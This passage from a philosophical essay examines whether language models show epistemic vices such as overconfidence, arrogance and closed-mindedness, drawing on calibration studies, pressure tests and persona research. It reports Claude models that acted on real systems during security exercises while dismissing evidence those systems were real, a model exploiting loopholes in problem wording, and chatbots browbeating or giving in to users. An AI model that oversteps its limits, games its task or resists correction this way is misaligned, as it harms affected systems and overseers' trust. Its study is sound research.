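Later models are more capable, but at least one of them was still far too confident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that by its own estimate it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then tried to settle them all over about three weeks in August 2026. The researchers excluded 13 problems because each was already solved, had no clear true-or-false statement, or had a loophole in its wording that the model exploited.

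For the remaining 87, its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, but a mathematician who relied on the forecasts would have been badly misled. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

The ranking was much better, at 0.714. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 rated in the seventies and 3 of the 8 rated in the eighties. It failed to solve the only one rated at 90%. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it often found a useful structure in a problem but repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction for a full proof. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and sometimes lose years to it. The design also made the model look worse, because choosing only the promising problems from a large set will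 include some whose ratings were too high by chance. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points.

On easy tasks the overconfidence shrinks or reverses. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and underconfident on simple science questions. The researchers also asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and present age, and to estimate the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years. For a one-year margin, the average estimate was 34%, while the true probability was under 10%.

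People show the same hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues favour an explanation that involves no motive. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones, just as a fuel gauge that hardly moves from the middle reads too high when the tank is nearly empty and too low when it is full. Arrogance gives no reason to expect underconfidence on easy questions.

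Difficulty doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because models also differ on the same task. Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time with a stated confidence of 98%. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89% confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time and stated 98%. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished questions to fifteen models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

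In that test, each company's larger models were better calibrated than its smaller ones, which suggests that calibration is partly an ability. The modesty of several Claude models, from Sonnet in 2025 to Fable 5 in 2026, looks more like a disposition, perhaps one that Anthropic's training encouraged.

### What post-training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They took the probability a model gave to each option as its confidence in that option. The average calibration error rose from about 6 points before post-training to about 22 points afterwards in the usual chat format, although the models had become slightly more accurate. So post-training affected the token probabilities as well as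 the wording, and the probabilities that looked so informative in the medical study became too extreme.

DeVilling attributes this effect of post-training to human raters marking down expressions of doubt. The evidence for that is mostly indirect. DeVilling cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over physicians' replies, although nobody had separately checked the replies for accuracy. This suggests that presentation can influence people's preferences, but the replies may have differed in warmth and length as well as in confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models, the programs that learn to predict raters' choices, often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Training a language model using such a program makes it overconfident. However, a reward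 model can exaggerate a mild human preference, so the finding is stronger evidence about the training signal than about the raters.

Developers could reward honest doubt instead. The Brier score would do this if they used it as a penalty. Suppose a model's answer has a probability q of being right and it states a confidence of p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

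The last term doesn't depend on the probability the model states, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. Claiming 95% for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct adds 0.1225 to the expected penalty, and so does claiming 25%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which researchers trained a model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. Much of the overconfidence in today's models is therefore avoidable. It is a disposition that training instilled in models that have a real but limited ability to judge which answers are doubtful.

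### Whether being too sure is a vice

Cassam counts overconfidence among the vices behind the planning of the Iraq war. In *The Anatomy of Vice* he adds that underconfidence deserves to be called a vice at least as much, though he says people rarely recognise it as one. Like Dolin's over-humble man, underconfident people abandon their beliefs too easily, and they lose knowledge when those beliefs are true and well founded.

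Misjudgement in models mostly doesn't qualify as a vice. The same model can be too sure of its answers to hard questions and not sure enough of its answers to easy ones. Errors in one direction could suggest a settled bias, but it would be odd to attribute two opposite vices to a model depending on the difficulty of the question. A weak sense of difficulty explains both errors, and that is a failure of competence. The forecasts about conjectures are a slightly better candidate for vice, because mistaking a promising start for a proof is a recognisable kind of hasty thinking. However, one experiment in one branch of mathematics can't show that the habit is general.

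Overstatement is harder to excuse when a model has usable signs of its own uncertainty but still words every answer equally firmly, because it has the information it needs to hedge. Whether this makes overstatement a vice depends on the account of vice, but no account, including Cassam's, would make it arrogance without further evidence.

### Superbia and hubris

Cassam describes an arrogant person as someone with a stable disposition to behave, think and feel as if he were superior. In *Intellectual arrogance*, Tanesini (2023) distinguishes two forms. People with superbia base their self-esteem on being better than others. They treat discussions as contests, humiliate opponents to win, and get angry when someone won't back down. People with hubris are more aloof. They act as if they were invulnerable and owed nothing to anyone, like Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, and often seem to think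 that a view must be true because it is theirs.

Tanesini argues against Valerie Tiberius and John Walker, who think arrogance includes a belief in one's own superiority. Some arrogant people sincerely deny that they are superior, and some doubt their abilities, yet they act in superior ways and often feel superior. As in *The Mismeasure of the Self*, she traces arrogance to attitudes towards oneself, which are overall evaluations such as liking one's own cleverness. In arrogant people, these attitudes serve the need to feel good about themselves rather than the need to be accurate. Such people value knowledge mainly for the social rank it brings.

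On this account, a model's lack of beliefs about its own superiority is not enough to dismiss the charge of arrogance against chatbots. One would have to ask whether anything in the model functions to protect a flattering view of itself or to defend its rank.

The nearest thing to evidence is another result from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They showed models a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how confidence was measured. The researchers call this an "ownership bias", and it resembles the attitude of a hubristic person who takes a view to be true because it is his.

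But the models hadn't come up with these answers. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, including the three wrong ones, so "own" meant only that the text stood in the assistant's part of the conversation. In post-training, that part usually contains good answers, and a model could have learned to treat the position as a sign of correctness without anything like pride. A better test for superbia would threaten the model's standing. Researchers could tell it that a rival system had beaten it, then see whether it rated the rival's answers lower or became more confident in its own. Tanesini reports that people with defensive high self-esteem react to negative feedback by disparaging the views of outsiders.

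Some evidence points away from superbia. When Gao and colleagues increased the activity of the neurons they had linked to false answers, the models generally became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it. In DeVilling's transcript, the chatbot that made up the time in Tokyo apologised as soon as the user objected. Speakers who need to win an argument don't give way so easily. Other chatbots keep their first answer despite every correction, but that could be closed-mindedness without arrogance.

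Tanesini allows that people can be arrogant without thinking about status. Shoppers who block a supermarket aisle with their trolleys may not have considered anyone else. She counts this as arrogance because being able to ignore other people's needs is a mark of status and helps to preserve it. A chatbot that lectures an expert on the expert's own subject behaves a little like these shoppers, but it is hard to see what status it has or could lose. The company that sells it does have status, and Tanesini argues that corporations can be arrogant too.

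People readily attribute character to AI systems that lack it. In the Carnegie Mellon press release, Cash compares Gemini to a friend who swears he is great at pool. The friend's boast probably protects his self-image, but Gemini's estimate can be explained without that motive. Cash and colleagues also cite research in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a human who gave the same response. If people attribute more confidence to an AI for the same words, they may well attribute more arrogance to it too.

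### Harm to the listener

An obstructivist could reply that it does not matter what attitude, if any, lies behind arrogant speech, because the speech harms listeners either way. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam describes an expert so dogmatic and arrogant that non-experts stop listening and miss out on what the expert knows. With chatbots, the usual harm is instead that people listen too readily, and the uniform tone does not warn them when an answer is unreliable.

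Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is 70% sure and makes 15 mistakes, and on the other 50 it is 98% sure and makes one. If it marks the doubtful answers, a user with time to check 50 will catch 15 of the 16 mistakes. If every answer sounds equally confident, the user can only choose at random and will catch about eight.

Overstatement does real harm even without a motive, but a courteous chatbot can overstate as much as a haughty one. Intimidation is a harm more particular to arrogance. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery when he gave the right year, and someone less sure, on a less obvious question, might give up a true belief under that sort of pressure. They would lose the knowledge whether or not there was any contempt behind the words. But this harm doesn't show that the chatbot is arrogant, since a recorded announcement can humiliate a passenger as much as a rude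 guard can, and only the guard is arrogant. We would have reason to change the recording and perhaps to criticise whoever wrote it.

Among the vices Cassam recognises, overstatement is more like obscurity than arrogance. He thinks some writers are obscure because they want to seem deep, while others simply write that way, for no purpose. If obscurity can be a vice without a motive, so could overstatement by a model that has usable evidence of its own uncertainty, provided the model is the sort of thing that can deserve criticism. This would be a shallow vice of expression and would imply nothing about how the model regards itself or its users.

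## Closed-mindedness: refusing or failing to consider evidence

A speaker who sounds too sure may still be easy to correct. The chatbot that made up the time in Tokyo withdrew its answer at the first objection. The voice version of ChatGPT, however, kept its count of the letters in "seventeen" through every correction. When people behave like that, others usually complain that they won't listen. Battaly's analysis of closed-mindedness makes that complaint more precise.

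### The parts of Battaly's definition

Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, describes a man called Paul, who believes that people who commit crimes can never change. He calls education in prisons ridiculous when it comes up in conversation, and he scrolls past an article in favour of programmes for released prisoners. Battaly defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and each part of that definition covers more than Paul's case.

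Engaging seriously with an option means assessing it on its merits. Paul notices the ideas he rejects, but other closed-minded people ignore ideas, are oblivious to them, or never look beyond friends who agree with them. Options include questions, methods and sources as well as ideas and evidence. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017), a plain-language version of the argument, gives the example of a person who dismisses poor Americans as sources of information about their own poverty.

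Philosophers disagree about what makes an option relevant. Externalists say it must be objectively likely to be true, and internalists say the thinker must have good reason to think it's likely. On either view, a geographer who ignores the claim that the Earth is flat isn't closed-minded, because in ordinary surroundings that claim isn't a relevant option.

Paul is also dogmatic, which is narrower than being closed-minded: a dogmatist is unwilling to engage seriously with alternatives to a belief he already holds. Battaly contrasts Paul with Pauline, who starts with no opinion about prisoners and forms one while ignoring the evidence that such programmes work. Pauline is closed-minded but not dogmatic. A person can have either failing about a single subject, and can have it even when the belief in question is true.

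Closed-mindedness doesn't require a refusal to consider evidence, though dogmatism does. Indoctrination can leave someone unable to see evidence that they would gladly consider, and Battaly counts that person as closed-minded even though it isn't their fault. To show that a chatbot is closed-minded, it is therefore enough to show that it can't properly consider corrections, whether or not it wants to resist them.

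Taken literally, though, "inability" covers too much. A calculator can't engage with objections, and nobody can consider a book they have never heard of. The word presumably applies only to something that can assess evidence in general but fails to do so in some area. Language models seem to meet that condition, since they routinely assess arguments.

### Whether it takes a motive

Many people would say that the indoctrinated man has suffered an injury, and that real closed-mindedness is motivated. If Kruglanski is right about the need for closure, Paul's dismissals spare him the discomfort of an open question. If a chatbot has nothing like that discomfort, its failure to take in a correction seems more like an inability than a refusal.

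Battaly can accept much of this. She separates "effects-vices", which are bad because of their effects on knowledge, from vices that also involve bad motives. The indoctrinated man has an effects-vice, and Paul may have both kinds.

*Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness* (Khorasanee, 2024) gives a different account, in which open-minded people weigh claims impartially, update their beliefs to match, and don't screen out claims because of their conclusion or source. Khorasanee imagines someone who books a hiking holiday for a group and avoids bad reviews of a favourite route, perhaps unconsciously. That person is closed-minded. If an accidental website setting hid the same reviews, the choice would be just as badly informed, but the person wouldn't be closed-minded, because the screening wouldn't come from their own mental processes.

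This distinction is useful for language models because it doesn't depend on discomfort or any other feeling. A gap in the training text resembles the website setting, while a model that discounts a correction because it conflicts with an earlier answer resembles the hiker avoiding bad reviews.

### A model and its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this by asking models questions with two possible answers, mostly about the latitude of a city. After the model chose, a new prompt reported what another language model had answered and how accurate that adviser was, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion. In half of the trials, they also replaced the model's first answer with "xx", so that it had to decide again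 without seeing what it had chosen, which nobody can do with human subjects.

Probability theory says how far a disagreement should move the model. If its confidence in the first answer is c and the adviser's accuracy is a, its new confidence should be

c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model should still keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own initial confidence.

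The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under every condition. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85% of cases if its first answer was hidden but in only 39% if it was visible. Comparing the model's final confidence with the correct figure suggests that this is not plain stubbornness. The table gives the average difference between the two in percentage points, where a plus sign means the model was too sure of its first answer.

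| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no opinion | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreed | −30 | +9 |

With its first answer hidden, the model gave criticism about 2.6 times the weight it deserved, but gave agreement roughly the right weight. In the example above, overweighting criticism that much would cut the model's confidence from 80% to about 37% and reverse its answer. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose opinion carries no information, usually got the model to change its answer unless its confidence was above 77%.

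Seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident, although it had learned nothing new. When the adviser disagreed, this overconfidence partly offset the model's overreaction to criticism, so the visible answer made the model harder to persuade but its confidence more accurate.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the error about three times in four, so it was not just copying. The effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. It then changed its mind about as often as when the answer was hidden (33% against 31%). They suggest that the model has a drive to stay consistent with itself. GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI models from 2024, also stuck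 more closely to answers they could see.

This attachment resembles dogmatism because the model treated the same claim differently depending on whose it was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar preference for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. But the model in Kumaran's experiment also gave in far too readily, and we would not call someone closed-minded if they dropped most of their opinions whenever a stranger disagreed. These opposite errors in one small model are poor evidence of a single closed-minded disposition.

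### Reasoning that drifts towards its starting point

A thinker can also become entrenched without talking to anyone else. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that reason at length before reaching a conclusion. Suppose a woman thinks a bill has a 60% chance of passing and is about to read up on it. Her reading may raise or lower her estimate, but if she can already predict that it will raise it, she should have raised it before she started. A rational thinker's changes of mind therefore can't be predictable from her initial estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

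The Martingale Score is the slope of the line that best fits the changes of belief when one plots them against the starting beliefs:

M = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

Here bᵢ is the starting belief on question i, Δᵢ is how much it changed, and the bars mark averages. For example, two thinkers might consider the same four questions.

| Starting belief | Anna's change | Ben's change |
|---|---|---|
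| 0.2 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

Anna's score is 0 because her starting belief doesn't help predict which way it will change. Ben's is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. He ends up more confident in whichever answer he leaned towards at the start.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on contested opinions from an internet forum, and on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured a conclusion at the start and at the end. A positive score means that beliefs that started higher tended to move upwards more. With a score of 0.10, for example, a belief starting at 0.9 moves upwards by 0.08 more than one starting at 0.1. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging about 0.04 for forecasts,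 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides looked more promising, since no score differed significantly from zero in the 18 set-ups where copies debated forecasts.

A positive score could also arise without closed-mindedness, if a model understates its view at first and its later sentences then seem to drift towards that view. But that kind of drift ought to make forecasts better, and He and colleagues found that forecasts were worse in the set-ups where the score was further from zero. With a score of about 0.04, the models did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The study found no such link for the conference papers, where the right answer is a matter of opinion.

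Psychologists would attribute Ben's habit to confirmation bias. This bias is a fault in weighing evidence, so it counts against a model on Khorasanee's account, but people who say that a chatbot won't listen have a different failing in mind. He et al. studied how models reason by themselves and left the models' response to new outside evidence for later work.

### Arguments about what year it is

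In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out two months earlier. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet. It correctly gave the current date as February 2023 but said that this was before December 2022. When the user objected, it insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user to admit being wrong and apologise. The chatbot had already stated the correct date, so ignorance of the date doesn't explain its replies.

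Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy came almost three years later. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Karpathy was testing the model the day before its release on 18 November, and that other people replied with stories of failing to convince models of who held political office. A language model without a clock should expect its training text to be out of date. Developers take months to release a trained model, and people then use it for months or years, so nearly every conversation takes place after the training text ends. The possibility that it was already 2025 was therefore highly relevant in Battaly's sense, even before Karpathy offered any proof. It was also relevant on the internalist view, provided the model had learned how developers release such systems, which plenty of its training text would have explained.

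The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* hints at how the model avoided the conclusion. It describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". A model that reads every mention of the present as fiction can accept any number of proofs without changing its belief about the date. In another thread, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a commenter guesses that this is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make a model believe strange things about its situation. If so, that would explain why the model was so suspicious of a man telling it the date.

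Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could look things up, but not when Karpathy told it. Khorasanee would call this screening by source, which can be sensible when the source is unreliable, but users are almost always right about what year it is.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

In a more serious case, made public in 2026, several Claude models got into real computer systems during security exercises after a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the internet. Their instructions said they were in a simulation. In an analysis published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real.

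The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed each piece of evidence the model had seen to a separate copy of it, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model clearly called the evidence real in only about 1% of its reasoning steps. It usually described what it found as part of the simulation, and took convincing details as proof that the simulation was a good one. Battaly's historical example of this kind of thinking is Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century American doctor who believed that enslaved people had no agency and made up a mental illness to explain why they tried to escape.

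Some gap between the two percentages is reasonable, because the model had been given a reason to expect a simulation, and a good simulation contains realistic details. But small signs of a real system should add up. If the chance that the system is real starts at 1%, and each sign is twice as likely in a real system as in a simulation, ten independent signs multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 91%. The true figure would be lower because the actual signs weren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce them all. Even so, the model's answers moved in the wrong direction. When the researchers paused the record at successive points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility almost 90% of the time soon after settling on its plan, and almost never by the time it had carried the plan out.

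The copies read the evidence well enough, but Anthropic found that the model was more likely to continue a course of action once it had started on it. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came after the reminder. This resembles the influence of the visible first answer in Kumaran's experiment, but over hours of work instead of a single question.

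There is also weak evidence of something more like a motive. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic treats such results cautiously, and small changes in a question's wording altered the answers. The researchers found no single cause in training, and newer Claude models showed less of this biased reasoning.

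### When closing one's mind is the right thing to do

Battaly doesn't think closed-mindedness is always a vice. She imagines a woman who knows that two and two make four and wakes up in Oceania, the state in Orwell's *1984*, where official lies are everywhere. In an ordinary place, the woman could ignore the claim that two and two make five without being closed-minded, because the claim wouldn't be relevant. Battaly assumes, for the sake of argument, that an option becomes relevant when it is widespread enough, just as the possibility that a barn is a painted front becomes relevant in a district full of fake barns. On that assumption, the woman is closed-minded if she refuses to engage with the claim in Oceania.

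Battaly argues that the woman should be closed-minded anyway. If she gives every lie a fair hearing, she may come to believe some of them, and she will have no time for anything else. Firmly refusing to consider them protects her true beliefs and her time, which makes closed-mindedness an "effects-virtue", at least in the sense that it limits the damage. Battaly leaves open whether the woman still *knows* that two and two make four, since she could so easily have been wrong in such a place.

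The argument holds only if the person already has knowledge to protect and their surroundings are full of falsehoods. Paul meets neither condition, although he may believe that he meets both, as many closed-minded people do.

A related dispute is whether, in ordinary surroundings, someone can dismiss evidence against what she knows and still know it. Sosa points out that if you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it can seem wise to ignore such evidence. Cassam thinks that someone who dismisses relevant evidence she can't refute loses her justification, and therefore her knowledge. Jeremy Fantl thinks she can sometimes keep her knowledge. Sosa's view falls between these: she keeps a basic kind of knowledge but not the reflective kind.

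A chat can quickly become a hostile setting. The model has what it learned in training, but a user who argues for a flat Earth over twenty messages can put falsehoods into most of the text it is working from. Unlike the woman in Oceania, a chatbot also has a listener to consider. Someone who sincerely doubts the moon landings learns nothing from a flat refusal to discuss them. A chatbot can go through the arguments patiently with no intention of changing its answer. Battaly is inclined to call this charity or civility rather than open-mindedness, but it may be what the doubter needs.

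### Models under pressure to give up true claims

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five things that nearly everyone knows: the Earth is round, species evolved, people have landed on the moon, two and two make four, and the capital of Spain is Madrid. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without offering evidence against the claims, they appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model's convictions are only products of its training and so can't amount to knowledge. They also held the model to any concession it made.

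Every model from October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us". Some of the newer models rejected such appeals and pointed out the trick, but the argument about training still worked on them. They first admitted that their confidence came from patterns in text, then treated this as a reason to doubt the claim itself, and finally withdrew the claim.

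The data behind this are limited. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in even one run, so the results don't show how often models give way. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, and they didn't test people with the same script.

The models defended the claim that the Earth is round while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. None of them did what most people would probably do, which is to admit that the argument is clever and that they can't answer it, but maintain that the Earth is round. Fantl would allow this response. Cassam's stricter view needn't forbid it either, because that view concerns *relevant evidence against* the belief, and "your knowledge came from training" isn't evidence against a round Earth in particular. It applies equally to everything the model has learned,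 so at most it is a reason to be less sure of everything, and it doesn't support a flat Earth.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, used more learned challenges. Their 90 test items draw on philosophical traditions, such as ancient scepticism or the Buddhist denial of a self, to undermine a model's claims to knowledge, its values, its authority or its identity. Models gave at least some ground on between 23% of items (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super) and 87% (Mistral's small Ministral 8B), and gave in completely on 1% to 12%. Some models recovered when the researchers pressed further, but Nemotron got worse in 32% of cases and recovered in 12%, so a model that withstands one challenge may not withstand several.

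Some of this yielding may not be a fault. Only 20 of the 90 items concern facts. The rest concern ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself, and a thoughtful person might soften their position on some of those. One item asks the model to defend the claim that its commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value, against the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that no single centre in the mind holds such commitments. An honest model could soften its position there. Two human judges who rated the same 30 responses agreed only 70% of the time on whether the model had held its position.

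### How to tell firmness from closed-mindedness

The two pressure studies reward models for keeping their answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score. Gemini 3's behavior in its argument with Karpathy might have scored well. Sokol and colleagues mention earlier work in which large models sometimes gave up answers too readily and sometimes kept answers they should have revised. A fair test needs questions where the model is wrong and the user is right, as well as questions where the user is only insistent.

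Evidence against a model's answer is anything more likely to occur if the answer is wrong than if it is right, and it should make the model less confident. Karpathy's statement that it was 2025 was strong evidence, since people seldom get the year wrong. An appeal to friendship is not evidence about the shape of the Earth, because a user could make it equally well whether the Earth was flat or round. The opinion of an adviser who is right half the time is not evidence either, though it persuaded Gemma. A model is at fault if it ignores evidence or gives way to something that isn't evidence.

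A model's stated confidence doesn't show whether it refused to consider evidence or failed to. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that the probabilities a model gives to its answers follow the evidence, while its stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. A chatbot that says it is certain after five corrections may only be reporting that it has committed to its answer.

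Comparing the model with a fresh copy of itself is more informative, as in Anthropic's analysis. Someone could give a new copy of ChatGPT's voice version the letters of "seventeen", which the first copy had spelled out correctly, and ask how many are e's. If the new copy said four, the first had been defending its answer against evidence it could read. If the new copy also said three, the problem was counting, and further correction would not have helped.

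## Whether there is a character behind the failures

Asking a fresh copy of a model the same question can show that the first copy was defending its answer and hadn't simply miscounted. But the two copies have identical parameters, so the fault seems to lie in one conversation, and it is odd to call a ten-minute conversation dogmatic. A vice has to belong to something. A person's vices obviously belong to that person, but a chatbot's could belong to the trained network, the assistant character the network presents, the conversation, the company that built the chatbot, or the people whose ratings shaped it.

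### Explaining an error by the thinker, the job or the machinery

In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam takes his idea of structural explanation from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who points out that people's places in larger wholes, such as firms and families, limit what they do. His best case for a sub-personal explanation is the American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the Senate committee, analysts preferred reports that supported the idea and treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive, and many of them didn't think it significant when UN inspectors found no active programmes. We needn't suppose that the analysts were unusually dogmatic, because nearly everyone is prone to confirmation bias.

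Cassam doubts, though, that calling something a bias stops it from being a vice. Biases are universal and mostly unconscious, but so is wishful thinking, which he counts as a vice. If nobody could control their biases, biases would not be vices, but researchers disagree about whether people can control them. The analysts also knew that such biases exist, so Cassam thinks it fair to criticise them for not guarding against theirs.

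A sub-personal explanation works well for an invented birthday, since any network that learns by predicting text will tend to get facts wrong if they appeared only once in its training data. A structural explanation covers some of the guessing, because every developer faces tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Neither explains why Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more SimpleQA questions than GPT-5, since both are large networks of the same general kind and their developers faced the same tests. That difference comes from the particular models, much as the treatment of Shinseki came from Rumsfeld himself and not from his office. But it doesn't show that either model has a character, since two thermostats from the same factory can also differ.

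### The network, the conversation and the persona

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the things associated with a language model would have beliefs and desires, if anything did. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the network itself, the only candidate that lasts, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. It can write as a physician in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in the next. A particular computer is no better a candidate, since it may serve many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different states.

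Chalmers and others therefore look to the network as it runs on a single conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the written transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and he calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network stores internal results as it processes each token and uses them later. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, and this plan, which wasn't in the transcript, influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

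If a plan can persist through a conversation, a commitment presumably can too. That seems to have happened in Claude Mythos 5's security exercise, where separate copies read the evidence better than the model already at work. The fault lay in the state that run had got into. On Cassam's account, a conversation could perhaps have a bad attitude or think badly, but it is too short to have a character trait. The network's tendency to get into such states lasts longer, just as a person's short temper lasts longer than any one outburst.

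The remaining candidate is the persona. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the "persona selection model" that Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the same year. On this model, a network learns to simulate many people and fictional characters in pretraining, because working out what sort of person is writing helps it predict the next word. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant.

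In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to locate this character. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from teacher and librarian at the assistant end to demon and sage at the other. In one long conversation, a user kept asking a model about its own experience, and the model's activity drifted away from the assistant end until it claimed to be conscious. It stopped making such claims when the researchers kept its activity near the assistant end.

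If vices belong to the persona, Gemini 3's suspicion of Karpathy is a trait of the character called Gemini, as jealousy is a trait of Othello. But writing Othello didn't make Shakespeare jealous, and people don't criticise Othello in quite the way they criticise a jealous neighbour. Beckmann and Butlin think the assistant is more than a role. For example, when the assistant plays Voldemort, it still refuses harmful requests, while a model that training has pushed further into the part does not. The model might be better compared to an actor who has played one part all day for years and has no life offstage.

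*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by values that stay the same while behaviour varies with the situation. It also raises the possibility that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many writers, whose values may not fit together. Such an assistant could behave badly in regular ways without having a character that explains why.

### Isolating a tendency to confabulate

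In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in work published by Anthropic, introduced "persona vectors", a way to find and control character traits inside a network. One of their three main traits was a tendency to confabulate, which they call hallucination. The others were evil and sycophancy. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out the procedure. Researchers write five instructions that tell a model to show the trait and five that tell it not to. They put 20 questions to the model under each instruction, which gives 200 answers. A network processes each token in a series of layers, and its state after each layer is a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers average these numbers over each answer at one layer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtract:

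v = (average state when showing the trait) − (average state when not showing it)

If a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the vector would be (4, 0), so only the first number would matter to the trait. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the state h while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Chen and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Beckmann and Butlin report that the vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow training produces, and that different vectors shifted together during it.

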